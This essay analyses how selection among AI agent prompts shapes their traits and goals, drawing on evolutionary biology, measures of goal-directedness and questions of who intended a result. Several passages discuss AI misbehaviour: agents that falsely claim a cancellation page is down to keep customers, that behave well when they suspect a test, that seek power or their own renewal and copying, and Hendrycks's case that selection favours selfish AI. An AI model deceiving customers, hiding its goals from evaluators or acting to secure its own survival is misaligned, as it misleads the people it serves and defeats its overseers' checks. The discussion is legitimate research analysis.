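Even if the controls show that flattering agents spread by selection, it doesn't follow that users like flattery. In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There is selection of a trait if individuals with it are fitter on average than those without it, but there is selection for the trait only if having it causes them to do better.

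*Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010) returns to the example of a toy containing large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones, with a stack of discs whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. When someone shakes it, only the green balls reach the bottom. If reaching the bottom counts as success, there is selection of green balls but selection for small size, since a small red ball would also have got through.

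The covariance in the Price equation measures selection-of. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) say that a closely related equation cannot separate selection on a trait from selection on correlated traits. Lande and Arnold's *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (1983) offers a way to separate them when the traits are only partly correlated.

Suppose customers cancel some agents and keep others. Compared with the original population, the remaining agents refuse requests less often, by 0.5 standard deviations (a measure of how much agents typically differ), and admit their own mistakes less often, by 0.4 standard deviations. These changes, −0.5 and −0.4, are the selection differentials. The two traits have a correlation of 0.8 because cautious wording in a prompt tends to produce both. Someone who looked only at the admissions would conclude that customers cancel agents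 for admitting mistakes.

Lande and Arnold's method treats an agent's relative fitness as a sum of contributions from its traits:

w = 1 + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + error

In this equation z₁ is the rate of refusals and z₂ the rate of admissions, each in standard deviations from the average. β₁ is the selection gradient on refusals, meaning how much fitness changes with refusals when admissions stay the same, and β₂ is the gradient on admissions. A selection differential equals the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is the first term of the Price equation again. Taking the covariance of both sides of the sum with each trait in turn gives two equations:

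s₁ = β₁ + 0.8β₂

s₂ = 0.8β₁ + β₂

So each differential combines direct selection on the trait with a share of the selection on the other one. If P is the matrix of correlations, the pair of equations is s = Pβ, and multiplying both sides by the inverse of the matrix gives β = P⁻¹s. With a correlation of r between two traits, this works out as:

β₁ = (s₁ − rs₂) / (1 − r²) = (−0.5 + 0.32) / 0.36 = −0.5

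β₂ = (s₂ − rs₁) / (1 − r²) = (−0.4 + 0.4) / 0.36 = 0

On these figures, customers cancelled agents for refusing. There was no direct selection against admitting mistakes, and candour fell only as a by-product, by 0.8 times the selection on refusals.

A gradient can have the opposite sign to its differential. Lande and Arnold studied bugs stranded on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm. *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2017) covers the data on 94 of them, of which 39 were alive. The thorax differential was −0.06, which would suggest that a small thorax helped slightly. But the gradient on thorax size was +0.58. Bugs with a large thorax tended to have long wings, and selection against long wings was strong, with a gradient of −0.74.

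The method divides selection only among the traits that somebody measured. If agents that refuse a lot are also slow, and customers left because of the delay, an analysis that omits speed will wrongly attribute the departures to the refusals. An outside cause that affects both a trait and success can mislead in the same way. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, gives the example of male birds in good condition, which might grow long tails and win more mates even if the tails made no difference. Malte Andersson tested this in widowbirds by cutting some males' tails and gluing extra length onto others, and found that longer tails did bring more mates. Similarly, if large AI clients write better instructions and also renew every contract out of inertia, the behavior those instructions produce could seem to earn the renewals.

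Svensson also points out that the regression treats each trait as affecting fitness directly, when one may act through another. This matters for prompts. Suppose "Be very cautious" makes agents refuse, and refusals make customers leave. If an analyst includes both the phrase and the refusal rate in the regression, the phrase's gradient can be zero even though the phrase caused those agents to fail. It is better to analyse the phrases and the behaviours separately, then run experiments that connect them.

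### Fodor's objection

In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that when two traits always occur together, natural selection cannot be for one and not the other. Every animal whose heart pumps also has a heart that thumps, so the survivors are the same whichever trait we suppose mattered. Unlike a breeder, natural selection has no mind with which to single out one of the traits. A law of nature about which trait wins could also single one out, but they think success depends too much on circumstances for such laws to exist.

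The order-number sentence from the customer-service example is in the same position, since every copy both exposed mix-ups and lengthened replies. Lande and Arnold's method can't separate two effects with a correlation of 1, because the divisor 1 − r² is then zero and the matrix has no inverse.

Estimates become unreliable well before the correlation is perfect. At a correlation of 0.99, differentials of −0.5 and −0.495 put all the direct selection on the first trait. If the second differential is −0.505 instead, a difference far smaller than most measurement errors, almost all of the direct selection moves to the second trait. Chong, Fung and Stinchcombe (2018), in *A note on measuring natural selection on principal component scores*, reduce this instability by measuring selection on combinations of traits and converting the results back. That may make the estimates more stable, but it can't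 separate the effects of pumping and thumping when the data include no animals that pump without thumping.

Sober replies that selection-for is a causal notion, and that scientists routinely separate causes from the things that accompany them. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that one can learn whether the whisky or the ice in a drink makes people tipsy by serving each without the other. Biologists do the equivalent when they disable one of two genes that always occur together, then the other, then both. One could in principle muffle a heart that still pumps, to separate the effects of its sound from those of its pumping. Sober also argues that dependence on context doesn't rule out laws, since gravity is lawful even though the gravitational pull on the earth depends on the position of everything else.

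Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini denied that natural selection, as biologists understand it, can distinguish a trait that causes success from the traits that accompany it, and they asked for a mechanism that does so. They did not deny that there are facts about which trait causes success. Sober thinks no mechanism is needed to connect a trait's causing success with selection for that trait, because these are the same fact. He seems to be right, though the objection does show that a list of survivors is not enough to establish which trait was selected for.

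The experiment is easy to run on prompts. One version of the agent repeats the order number but trims its other sentences, so that its replies are no longer than before. Another adds the same number of words without mentioning the order. The firm randomly assigns customers to the versions and counts renewals. Sometimes an experiment is unnecessary because we can inspect the selector directly. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, quotes Fodor as accepting that the structure of a sorting toy determines what it sorts for. Similarly, the code of a prompt-search program can show what the program selects for. If it scores only the final number in an answer, politeness can affect the score only by changing that number.

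Such tests can fail to settle the question in a few ways, probably most often because the claim is about the past. A trial this month shows what today's customers reward, but the sentence may have spread two years ago, among customers who checked their orders more carefully. The firm can't bring those customers back, even if it can restore the old prompts and the old model. The trial supports the historical claim only to the extent that the relevant conditions have stayed the same.

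An intervention may also change more than the experimenter intended. Deleting one sentence from a prompt can alter a model's tone or how readily it uses a tool, and customers may be responding to those changes. Measuring the agent's other behaviour during the trial and trying several wordings of the same change both help to catch this.

Some effects are links in one causal chain. The sentence displays the order number, so the customer notices a mistake, so the refund goes to the right person, so the shop renews. An experiment can show that each link matters, but it can't single out one as the effect that selection favoured, because all of them caused the renewal. Philosophers have long had a similar dispute over whether a frog's fly-catching system is for catching flies, food or small dark moving things. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman defends the option of accepting that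 such indeterminacy is real, as it seems to be with vague words. Someone judging an AI system can likewise accept the indeterminacy and report the whole chain.

### One agent that edits itself

The cases so far have all involved a population. An agent that rewrites its own instructions every night has only one text, and each version of it has exactly one successor. Every version therefore has a relative fitness of 1, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero and the transmission term accounts for all the change in the text, however large.

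Nettle discusses experiments in which people pass a story along a chain, each retelling it to the next. There is no selection along the chain, yet the story changes a great deal and in consistent directions. In similar experiments with artificial languages, regular grammar appears within a few rounds. So a self-edited prompt can come to look well designed solely because of the biases of the model that edits it.

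The agent may also read a report of its failures and rewrite its instructions to avoid them. The text then improves because of what succeeded, but still without selection. Nettle compares this to Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which organisms change in response to their needs.

Recent work on selection without reproduction may give only limited support to the idea that a lone agent evolves by selection. Garson's theory of function, as we saw, allows for selection by retention alone, and the biologist Ford Doolittle makes a similar case about natural selection itself. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* explains that Doolittle imagines individuals that never reproduce or compete, but differ in how long they last. Traits that help them last become more common among the survivors. Godfrey-Smith calls this a pale analogue of the Darwinian process. One reason, given in *Overlapping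 attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, is that without copying and new mutations, selection may only sort the variety that was there at the start.

In *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) simulate an environment that produces units of two types, A and B. The units never reproduce, and regular disasters wipe them all out. At first the environment produces B at twice the rate of A. But each A changes the place where it appears so that the place produces more A in future, and this change outlasts the disasters. When resources were unlimited and only A altered its surroundings, A made up 83% of the population after two disasters. They conclude that selection needs some stability in the mix of types over time, which they call memory, but not parents and offspring.

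This resembles agents that start each session afresh but read a shared folder of notes from earlier sessions. A style of note could spread because it prompts later agents to write more notes in the same style. However, the simulation still has a population with at least two types. So does Doolittle's process, and *Exploring tumorigenesis as a process of phenotypic state-space exploration and selective funneling*, which applies the idea to tumours, stresses that the process requires some configurations to be lost as well as others to persist. An agent that has run for a year has persisted, but this can be evidence of selection only if there were other agents that differed from it and did not last.

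There may, however, be a population inside the agent's editing process. An agent that writes five drafts of its instructions, tries them all and keeps the best has a population of drafts. One that saves two hundred notes to memory and deletes those that haven't helped has a population of notes, and selects among them without copying any. Even an agent that goes back to the old version whenever the new one does worse is selecting between two variants. In each case, selection acts on the drafts or notes, not on the agent.

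To show that the agent kept versions because they succeeded, the records have to include the versions it rejected. For each candidate, they should give the full text, the score it got before the agent decided whether to keep it, and the decision. If the agent never rejected a candidate, the improvement came from rewriting. If it kept high-scoring candidates no more often than the rest, the score was not the selection criterion, even if the agent was instructed to use it.

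A long, steady-looking change in one agent is weak evidence of selection, because drift can produce it too. Suppose each edit moves the agent's rate of flattery 2 points up or down at random. After 100 edits, the rate will typically be about 20 points from where it began, so a rise from 25% to 45% is unremarkable. It would help to start several copies of the agent from the same text and let each edit itself separately. Drift would make the copies spread apart. If they all move the same way, the cause could be either selection for success or the model's habits.

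Two changes to the set-up can separate these explanations. The first hides the scores from the agent while it writes but still uses them to decide which drafts to keep. The second shows the agent the scores but keeps drafts at random. If the habit appears only with the first change, it came from keeping the drafts that scored well. If it appears only with the second, the agent wrote it in response to its scores. If it appears with both, and also in copies that never use the scores, it most likely comes from the model.

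## When a selected function amounts to a goal

Suppose that "Offer an alternative before cancelling", from the customer-service example, has the selected function of keeping customers. Someone who knows this can predict that the instruction will stay common as long as shops keep rewarding it, but not what an agent will do when a customer says "no offers, please" if no customer has said that before.

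For that, they would need to know whether the agent has the *goal* of keeping customers. An agent with the goal might ask why the customer is leaving, or claim that the cancellation page is down. An agent that only follows the instruction will skip the offer and cancel the subscription.

### Persistence and plasticity

The philosopher Sommerhoff (1950) and later Ernest Nagel looked for goals in behaviour alone, and identified two marks of them, persistence and plasticity. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance. A system also has plasticity if it can find that course from many starting points. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) illustrates both with a homing torpedo. If the noise of passing whales draws the torpedo off course, it turns back towards its target once they have gone, and it can find the target from the south or from the west.

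Lee and McShea devised measures of both marks, persistence and plasticity. They define persistence as how much more often than chance the system moves towards the goal after a disturbance. Plasticity depends on how much longer the system's path becomes as it starts further from the goal, compared with the path of a system that heads straight there. They tried the measures on bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and a person following a heat gradient. Both measures come in degrees and seem partly independent, so a system can have a lot of one and little of the other.

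The measures also apply to behavior that involves no physical movement. A tester could have the customer change the subject halfway through each conversation, then record how often the agent's next message returns to trying to keep the customer. If the agent does this 60% of the time, and an otherwise identical agent without the instruction does it 10% of the time, the difference is a rough measure of persistence.

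A ball rolling in a bowl is an old problem for this account, because it comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts, but few people would say it has a goal. Nagel excluded the ball by requiring a mechanism whose parts respond to one another and correct deviations, such as the speed governor on an engine. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, objects that a governor obeys natural laws just as the ball does, and sees no principled way to distinguish the two.

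An agent following a fixed rule can seem to pursue a goal, much as a ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push. An agent told to "end every message with a question" will revive a conversation after almost any interruption, so it may score well on persistence. But if the tester forbids questions, the agent has no other way to keep the conversation going, just as the ball stops behind a ridge in the bowl. Blocking the usual route therefore distinguishes goals from fixed rules better than disturbing the system does.

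### When a goal is the best prediction

Daniel Dennett proposed that we may attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it, an approach he called the intentional stance. It doesn't help with a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a curve. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it turns the heating on below 20 degrees" and "it tries to keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple and useful.

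Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a probability. On the device hypothesis, the system reacts to its inputs by some rule. On the agent hypothesis, it chooses the actions that best serve some goal, with occasional mistakes. Let M_d be the probability of the observed actions averaged over the possible rules, with more weight on the rules that seemed likelier beforehand, and let M_g be the same average over possible goals. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

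P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The rules could use only the square in front of the triangle and its last move, and the possible goals were the four balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability of its moves was e^−11.31 under the agent hypothesis and e^−18.16 under the device hypothesis, so the odds favoured an agent by more than 900 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to 1. They also favoured a device when the triangle followed the walls, though an onlooker might say that it wanted to avoid them.

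On another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to a different one. The agent hypothesis came out as more probable than the alternative only if agents could change goals. Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective because it depends on which hypotheses the observer allows. An auditor who allows only very simple rules as alternatives to agency will classify too many systems as agents.

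MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a supposed goal improves prediction over random guessing. The goal takes the form of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. For every level of success at the goal, they construct a model that reaches that level but is otherwise as random as possible. The system's maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the score of whichever model predicts it best:

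MEG = max E[ Σ ( log p(action) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here p(action) is the probability the model assigns to the action the system took, n is the number of actions available, and the sum runs over the system's decisions.

For example, a mouse can go left or right, and it goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best model also gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, while random guessing gets ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So does a mouse that always avoids it, because the measure detects any reliable relation to the cheese.

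### Whether any behaviour fits some goal

A common objection to all such measures is that any behaviour maximises *some* utility function, such as one that gives 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. By that standard the stone is a perfect maximiser, and knowing that a system has a goal doesn't help us predict what it will do.

Orseau and colleagues can answer by giving complicated goals a lower starting probability, so that a goal that merely restates the behaviour scores poorly. MacDermott and colleagues instead measure goals over outcomes in the world and exclude the system's own actions because, they point out, a language model would otherwise look maximally goal-directed towards the text it writes. Under their approach, having the customer still subscribed next month is a reasonable candidate for an agent's goal, while writing "May I suggest a smaller plan?" is a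 poor one. An auditor can get much of the same protection by writing down the suspected outcome before the test begins.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the measures show only how well a system fits somebody's model of it. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so a mouse that wanted to end up there would have no reason to prefer either direction. They worry that random movement would then count as pursuing the black hole. The MEG formula gives zero here, because the supposed goal predicts the mouse's movement no better than chance. MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that a low score indicates a lack of evidence for a goal and doesn't show that the goal is absent.

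Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, a customer-service agent might aim to keep the customer for a year, or only to get through today's conversation without a cancellation. MacDermott and colleagues prove a result that makes such goals harder to tell apart. If all of a system's influence on a later outcome passes through an earlier one, the system will score at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. We would therefore expect a high score for avoiding a cancellation today even from an agent that aims to keep the customer for a year.

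There will always be finer descriptions of a goal that no test has told apart. But a tester can tell apart any two that imply different behaviour in some situation, and an auditor needs only the distinctions that affect what the agent might do. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves do not object to using the measures as practical tools, as long as people state the assumptions.

### Goals inside the system

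Some writers think a system's goals should be identified by its inner states rather than its behaviour. Okasha argues that the same behaviour fits many different goals, and that the most promising common feature of goal-directed systems is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. This explains how a system can pursue something that doesn't exist. A salmon can head for the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up, because the fish still has a representation of it, which need not be conscious.

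In a language model, researchers can look for such a state by training a probe, a small program that reads information from the model's internal activity. But the model may not use the information the probe reads. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe predicted how firmly a model had settled on its next action, with a rank correlation of 0.77. When the researchers replaced parts of that internal state with parts from a case where the model preferred a different action, the model's behavior didn't reliably change. They caution that the state may still affect what the model does, because they tested only particular layers and directions.

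Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify from each network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this to show that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, so there is no shared pattern for a probe to find. The experiment is weak evidence about language models, because the networks were very simple and the classifier was given only their weights, not their activations.

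*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes intervention tests to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. To test for storage, one could alter the suspected representation of the goal and check whether the system then pursues something else. To test for stabilisation, one could disturb the representation and check whether it recovers. The first test is easy when the goal is written in a prompt, because anyone can edit the text, but much harder when the model inferred the goal from instructions that don't mention it.

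### Learning from what comes later

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks at a system's history instead. Butlin proposes that only a particular kind of learning or selection produces goals, and that one of two common ways of training AI does this and the other does not.

In supervised learning, a system gets an input, produces an output and then receives the correct answer. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned this way to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Calling one picture a panda had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the system's actions affect its next input, and it receives rewards instead of correct answers. DQN, which learned to play Atari games, had to make moves that scored no points immediately but led to points later.

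The method behind DQN, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose an agent first asks why the customer is leaving, which earns nothing, and then makes a suitable offer, which earns 1. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update removes half the error. After one success, the estimate for the offer is 0.5. In the next conversation, the error for the question is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0, or 0.45. Its estimate therefore rises to 0.225, only because the question leads to an offer that earns a reward.

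Butlin defines an agent as a system that has learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process sensitive to this kind of instrumental value. On this definition, a system that learns which of several slot machines pays best is not generally an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. A system that stops learning after training is still an agent, because its behaviour still comes from the right kind of learning. But a system that learned by supervised training to copy a reinforcement learner is not an agent, even if it behaves exactly the same way.

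This applies fairly directly to prompt search. Suppose prompt A makes an agent answer at once and prompt B makes it ask a question first. Customers rate the first reply 8 out of 10 with A and 4 out of 10 with B, but by the end of the conversation the agent has solved 50% of their problems with A and 70% with B. A search that scores single replies will keep A, because its scores leave out whatever B's question makes possible later. If the search scores whole conversations instead, it will keep B because asking the question leads to more solved problems.

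On Butlin's account, only scoring over whole episodes seems able to produce a goal. It resembles Monte Carlo control, a form of reinforcement learning that Butlin accepts as sufficient for having a goal. In Monte Carlo control, the system records the total reward that followed each action but doesn't represent where the action led. The resemblance is imperfect, because Monte Carlo control credits separate actions while a prompt search credits the whole prompt. The search program itself is like the slot-machine player, so it may have no goal of its own.

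A firm might score each reply with a model that predicts whether the customer will still be subscribed in a month. Later effects would then influence the selection through the model's predictions, even though the firm scores replies individually. This is close to the case of the copied reinforcement learner, and Butlin would presumably deny that the resulting agent has a goal.

An agent's selection history may settle which standards apply to it, but a perfect copy of a deceptive agent will deceive the same customers without sharing that history. A fixed script that asks a question and then offers a discount could be selected by a search that scores whole conversations, yet have no alternative when discounts are unavailable. Scoring whole episodes is a good reason to look for a goal, but we have to see how the agent behaves in new circumstances to tell whether it has one.

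### What selection adds to a language model

Natural selection had to build animals' capacity to pursue goals, and selection in computer experiments had to do the same for simulated creatures, which evolved networks for evaluating their own situation. Selection among prompts starts with a model that may already have this capacity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers gave a language-model agent a target in a grid and put a locked door in its way. The agent needed only a prompt stating the goal to fetch the key, open the door and reach the target in every trial.

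Selection may supply only the content of a goal. Suppose "Keep the customer subscribed" turns up in a prompt by chance and then spreads. The agent can pursue an outcome by several means because of the model's training, and it pursues this particular outcome because of the market. A goal can therefore appear in a single rewrite of the prompt, so a short history of selection is not evidence that the agent lacks one.

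A model can pursue an outcome that its prompt doesn't name. Given the instruction "Offer an alternative before cancelling", one model may take it literally, while another may infer that the shop wants to keep its customers and so may look for other ways to keep them. A firm could therefore turn a function into a goal by upgrading its model, even if the prompt stays the same.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests that language models learn to simulate many characters from their first training data, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, a prompt might bring out a different character, such as a pushy salesman. That character could then spread because of one thing it does well, and its other aims would spread with it as by-products.

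A tester can find out where the content came from by running the same model with the selected prompt, a neutral prompt, and a prompt that asks for easy cancellations. If the agent tries to keep customers only with the selected prompt, the content came from that prompt. If it tries to keep them with all three, the content probably came from the model's training, and selection among prompts doesn't explain it. Some content does seem to come from training. The agent in the grid was also drawn to goal-like objects that had no use, and the researchers suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

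### Why success leaves the motive open

Even a complete record of what selection favoured may not reveal what an agent is trying to do. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) considers a coding agent whose reward depends on passing tests and pleasing an automated grader. Training strengthens whatever patterns inside the model lead to rewarded behaviour. The resulting agent might want the reward itself. It might instead want something in the distant future, such as power, and earn rewards because they help it reach deployment. Or it might have several narrower drives, one for passing tests and one for saying what the grader likes.

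All of these could earn the highest possible reward, so selection on behaviour can't determine which one results. That must depend partly on what the model is likely to learn. Mallen and Shlegeris discuss several influences, including the habits the model picked up from imitating human text, and the possibility that networks tend to learn motives that are simple to represent or quick to act on. They also report the argument that distant aims are likely because there are so many of them. A commenter seems right to reply that counting possible motives shows little unless we know which of them a network tends to learn.

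A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the difference matters because the same behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, where the agent has new opportunities. The post also warns that the model leaves out an AI's own reflection, which could turn out to be the main influence on its motives.

Even after we distinguish selection for a trait from selection of it, we still have to find out what the agents want, if anything. Suppose experiments have shown that shops renew agents *because* their customers stay. The agents might want to keep customers, serve the shop, or be renewed, or they might want nothing and just have a habit of making offers.

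### Tests that block a route

These possibilities lead to different behaviour once a tester changes the circumstances:

| What drives the agent | The shop bans offers | Offers start driving customers away | The shop wants this customer to leave | The shop has already decided not to renew the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of making offers | Cancels as asked | Keeps making offers | Makes an offer | Makes an offer |
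| Keeping customers | Tries another way | Stops making offers | Tries to keep the customer | Tries to keep the customer |
| Serving the shop | Tries another way | Stops making offers | Lets the customer go | Tries to keep the customer |
| Being renewed | Tries another way | Stops making offers | Lets the customer go | Stops trying |

The middle two tests closely resemble criteria from animal psychology. Okasha describes two that Anthony Dickinson set for goal-directed action. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and keeps pressing after the experimenter makes the food unattractive, it is acting out of habit. The rat must also be able to learn when the food starts to depend on a different action. Okasha thinks this second criterion is too strict for animals, since a creature could act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn what causes what. A language-model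 agent can meet it more easily, because the tester can tell the agent that offers now drive customers away.

Each test needs many conversations and a comparison with the same model under a neutral prompt. It also needs a route that the agent didn't practise during selection. If earlier shops rewarded both offers and questions, an agent that switches from one to the other may just have two habits. Blocking several routes, including in new situations, makes this explanation less plausible.

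An agent may want an outcome but lack the ability to find another way to reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method from Tom Everitt and colleagues that accounts for this by measuring the agent's abilities separately, then assessing how fully it uses them. Okasha points out that people who have goals also sometimes give up. And an agent that wants to be renewed has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest making an AI a credible offer of high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that wants reward will accept, but one that wants to keep its influence may refuse so as not to reveal that goal.

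Treating any of these tests as a definition of a goal would be a mistake. Tugby argues in *The property of goal-directedness* that it is difficult to define goals by what a system *would* do without running into counterexamples, circularity or triviality. An auditor can still use the tests, because a test can be good evidence of a goal without defining what a goal is.

### Which system has the goal

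A sentence in a prompt can have a function, but the goal, if there is one, belongs to the running agent. Okasha similarly distinguishes an organism's traits from the whole organism. Evolutionary biologists often talk as if an organism were pursuing its own reproduction. He thinks this makes sense only if the organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they serve the same overall end. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This helps the parasite complete its life cycle. A biologist who assumed that everything the ant does serves the ant's own reproduction would not understand this behavior.

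Configurations can lack unity too. One instruction may have spread because it keeps customers, and another only because the model that rewrites prompts tends to preserve it. It would be misleading to say that such a configuration is "trying to survive in the market." Even when a configuration's parts do work together, the phrase describes how it was selected, not what the agent wants. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers. Biologists may say the bees want the queen's offspring raised instead, but Okasha doesn't think a bee really wants anything. Similarly, an agent can exist because of renewals without taking them into account.

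McShea would attribute a goal to the lineage as well. McShea argues that goal-directed things are persistent and plastic because something larger, which he calls a field, guides them. A bacterium follows a chemical gradient, and a lineage under natural selection follows its ecological surroundings, without anyone intending the result. For a lineage of prompts, the field would be the market. One could delete every instruction about offers and see whether later prompts find another way to keep customers. If they do, the firm can't solve its problem by deleting instructions, whether or not McShea is right to call this a goal.

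The market is the least convincing candidate for having a goal. Customers, shops and the firm want different things, so the market is unlikely to have much unity of purpose. "The market wants people to stay subscribed" is usually a loose way of saying that selection keeps favouring agents that keep people subscribed.

Suppose a regulator bans the offers that agents use to keep customers from cancelling. If the agents find other ways to keep customers that same afternoon, the agents themselves have the goal of keeping them. If they all cancel subscriptions as asked, and cancelling becomes difficult again only after several rounds of copying, then at most the lineage had that goal, and no agent was trying to keep customers in the first few rounds.

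## How to decide whether anyone intended the result

Suppose the tests show that the firm's customer-service agents have the goal of keeping people from cancelling. A regulator asks who wanted that, and the firm says nobody did, since no employee ever read the prompts. Even if that is true, the firm intended its agents to compete and chose renewed contracts as the measure of success.

Someone who runs such a process may intend the selection, the particular criterion it uses, or the trait that results, and often intends only some of these. A manager who tells the engineers to "copy whatever works" and lets them decide what counts as working intends selection but no particular criterion. Pilgrim and colleagues intended both the selection and its criterion in their simulated market, but not the silence that resulted. An engineer who types "Offer an alternative before cancelling" to reduce cancellations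 intends a trait without using selection at all.

Expecting a result is also different from intending it. A dentist knows that drilling will hurt, but doesn't drill in order to hurt anyone and would switch to a painless drill. Someone who charges agents for every word may likewise expect short answers without wanting them. So proving that someone knew what would happen doesn't prove that they intended it. Their knowledge may be enough to blame them, but that is a separate question.

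### Darwin's breeders

Charles Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with the breeding of animals and plants. According to *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025), he started from "methodical selection", in which people deliberately breed for a desired trait. He then used "unconscious selection" as a bridge to selection in nature, where nobody is choosing.

In one of Darwin's examples of unconscious selection, a man who keeps pointers gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of his own, with no thought of changing the breed. If enough owners do this for long enough, the breed changes anyway. Each owner chooses which dogs to breed by how well they hunt, but he never pictured the pointers of a century later, so he can't have intended them.

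Darwin also mentions two flocks of Leicester sheep, both bred purely from one man's stock. After more than fifty years they looked like different varieties, although neither owner had tried to produce one. Either selection or drift could have separated the flocks, but in both cases nobody intended the difference.

The firm is in much the same position as the pointer owner, but one step further from the result. It copies the agents that shops renew, and the shops decide what to base renewals on, which may be only monthly revenue. The firm and the shops could each describe their own criterion accurately without ever having thought about subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

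### When the selector notices

The answer to "who wanted this?" can change over time. Suppose that in March a manager learns from complaints that customers can't get the agents to cancel, and keeps copying the same agents. An intention formed in March can't explain why the trait spread in January, but it may explain why the trait is still there in June.

Whether anyone intended the result also depends on why the manager kept these agents. If the manager keeps them *because* they make cancelling hard, and this makes money, the selection has become methodical and the difficulty is an intended means to a profit. If the manager only wants renewals and puts up with whatever produces them, the difficulty is more like the pain of drilling, which is accepted but not intended.

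A manager who relies on a trait is hard to tell apart from one who merely tolerates it while everything is going well, but the two react differently when the trait disappears. Suppose a new version of the model starts cancelling subscriptions on request. A manager who was relying on cancellation being difficult will notice and try to make it difficult again, perhaps before any new renewal figures arrive. One who tolerated the difficulty will do nothing until renewals fall, and may then choose another remedy, such as a lower price. The same kind of test could show whether an agent has a goal.

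The evidence will mostly be dated records of who saw the trait, what they could have done about it and what they did. A rejected edit is especially useful if someone wrote down the reason. Missing records are weak evidence of innocence, because a firm that suspects a problem may avoid investigating it. Avoiding an investigation isn't the same as intending the result, though a court might treat the firm just as harshly.

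Knowledge can also be scattered through an organisation. The support staff may know that customers give up, while the data team, which decides which agents to copy, sees only the renewal figures. The firm then has the information, but no one uses it to guide the copying. On the definition used here, the firm intended the trait only if that information reached people who could change the copying and they acted to keep the trait.

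| Case | Intended selection? | Intended the criterion? | Intended the trait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breeder who wants floppy ears and picks puppies for them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Darwin's pointer owner | Yes | Yes | No |
| The firm before anyone notices the difficulty | Yes | Renewals, but not what earns them | No |
| The firm after a manager acts to preserve the difficulty | Yes | Yes | Yes, from then on |

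A language model could also intend the result. If one rewrites the firm's prompts, it might represent "fewer cancellations" as the outcome and write prompts to achieve it. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a more ambitious possibility, in which a model predicts what it needs in order to survive and be copied, then finds code that supplies it. The model would then have designed the resulting trait, though no human did. To find out whether a model intended the result, an auditor would have to test the model that writes the variants as well as the agent that carries them.

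### Selfishness and domestication

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will shape AI systems in ways their makers do not want. According to Boudry and Friederich, his argument begins with the claim that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection. Natural selection usually favours selfishness, since altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when it helps relatives or earns a favour in return. Hendrycks thinks these circumstances are unlikely to apply to AIs that surpass people in every respect. Competition also pushes companies and governments to adopt the most effective AIs and give them more autonomy.

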